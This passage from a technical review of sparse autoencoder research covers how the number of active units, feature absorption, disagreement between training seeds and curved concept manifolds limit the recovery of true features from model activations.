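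### The number of active units

Sparse autoencoders need a setting for how many units may be active, either directly or through λ. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows what can happen when this setting is wrong. The data came from a small network trained to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the other ten. The table gives the results for TopK autoencoders with 128 units. A feature counts as recovered if its overlap is 0.90 or more.

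| Active units k | Represented features recovered | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.0106 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.0017 |
| 9 | 23% | 0.0006 |
| 13 | 11% | 0.0003 |

Anyone who chose k by reconstruction error would have picked the worst dictionary. At about four active units, an ℓ1 autoencoder recovered 77%.

In SynthSAEBench, the setting had a more gradual effect. Allowing more active units raised recall but lowered precision, and no value made the units nearly perfect detectors. Having the correct average number of active units also does not guarantee success, as Korznikov and colleagues' results for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka show.

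### Features that occur together

Training for sparsity can produce a merged feature instead of the true child feature, as in the earlier parent-and-child example. If "dog" appears only together with "animal", an autoencoder may learn a combined dog-and-animal feature, and the "animal" unit then doesn't activate for dogs. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. The "animal" unit becomes misleading because it seems to detect animals in general but misses some of them.

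Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured the effect in autoencoders for Google's text-embedding model Gemini Embedding 2. With 512 units, one unit detected inputs that begin with the letter "a", including 96% of those that begin with "ab". With 2,048 units, the corresponding unit detected only 24% of the "ab" inputs. Another unit, whose direction was mostly "ab" with some "a" mixed in, detected 87% of them. (The true directions are unknown, so Peng and colleagues used features from their largest autoencoder in their place.)

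Absorption could be a permanent effect of the objective or a symptom of an autoencoder that is too small. Dorrell supports the first view. With a penalty on |s| and an unlimited number of features, the optimal dictionary assigns a separate feature to every ray that contains data points, so broad features keep splitting into narrower ones. Peng and colleagues support the second view. They prove that if the number of active features is limited and the data meet certain conditions, a large enough dictionary detects both parents and children. In their experiments, detection of "a" fell as the autoencoders grew, then recovered at the largest sizes, up to 131,072 units.

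The two theories concern different objectives, so both can be right. Peng and colleagues also found that the temporary drop disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active units as the largest one. Too strict a limit on active units therefore probably caused the drop in this case.

Ordinary correlations between features can also cause mixing. In SynthSAEBench, stronger correlations improved reconstruction but slightly reduced F1. An autoencoder with too few units can lower its reconstruction error by combining features that often occur together. Matryoshka training reduces the problem by requiring a small part of the dictionary to reconstruct the data on its own, which helps general features remain general.

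Merging does not explain why the autoencoders failed in Plascencia's experiment. He found no learned feature that met his definition of a merger of two true features, even when every true feature belonged to a parent–child pair. The autoencoders also did about equally badly with and without such pairs. But a child feature is active in only one in 1,024 data points, so the experiment does not separate the effect of dependence between features from the effect of rarity.

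### Disagreement between training runs

Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts, or *seeds*, often learn different features. Choi and colleagues compared TopK autoencoders with 12,288 units, trained on the image model CLIP, and found an average overlap of 0.56 after matching their features as closely as possible. At most one of two different sets of features can be the true one, so this is evidence against recovery of the true features.

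Choi and colleagues' own method achieved an overlap of 0.84 between seeds and a coefficient correlation of 0.78, averaged over four language and image models. These results were 18% and 36% better than the average of six other methods, and 2% and 13% better than the strongest competitor on each measure. The method takes more computation, and they tested it only on relatively small models.

Agreement between training runs is easier to measure than recovery of the true features, but it is weaker evidence that a method has found them. Across the methods in Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, agreement between seeds on the features had a correlation of 0.90 with feature recovery. However, PCA gives the same directions on every run and still fails to find sparse features. Runs that agree on the features may also disagree on the coefficients. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries,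 two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different units.

Other common measures are even less informative. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B but kept some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, versus 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few units, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. An autoencoder can therefore score well on these tests without learning features that match the true ones.

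### Curved concepts

All these methods assume that a concept is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts instead form *manifolds*, curves or surfaces in the space of activations. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a loop, and years, temperatures and colors also form smooth shapes. When the researchers moved the activations along such a shape, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

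For example, data spread evenly around a circle have no preferred directions, so they don't determine a unique dictionary, just as with Gaussian coefficients. An autoencoder can use a few features that together span the plane of the circle, or many features that each cover a short arc. The arcs may fall in different places when the autoencoder is trained with different seeds, and no placement is more correct than another.

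Bhalla and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres and spirals. TopK autoencoders represented each shape with a compact group of features only when about four units were active. With more active units, they spread each shape over many redundant features. Five kinds of autoencoder trained on Llama's activations did the same, and needed far more features to reconstruct a shape than the number of dimensions it occupies. Many features responded to only a limited stretch of a shape. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years.

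Peng and colleagues defend the idea that individual directions are real. They argue that small autoencoders find only the most common features, so dictionaries of different sizes should differ but share many features. In tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 units had a match in each of five larger autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while the median for principal components was 1%.

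These tests counted two directions as a match if their overlap was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. An overlap that high is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but matched directions can still differ considerably. Peng and colleagues also did not test whether the shared features belong to curved shapes. Their results are strong evidence that much of a dictionary is reproducible, but both the matched and unmatched features could still include curved concepts.

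Sparse autoencoders can also fail when no feature is curved. Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a straight direction by construction, yet no autoencoder recovered them perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore attribute the main limitation to the autoencoders and their training. Bhalla and colleagues think sparse autoencoders can still be useful for curved concepts. They group features by which ones tend to activate together or exclude one another. On synthetic data, this grouping recovered the known shapes even when the autoencoder had spread them over many features. It was less reliable on Llama, because some features respond to parts of several concepts.
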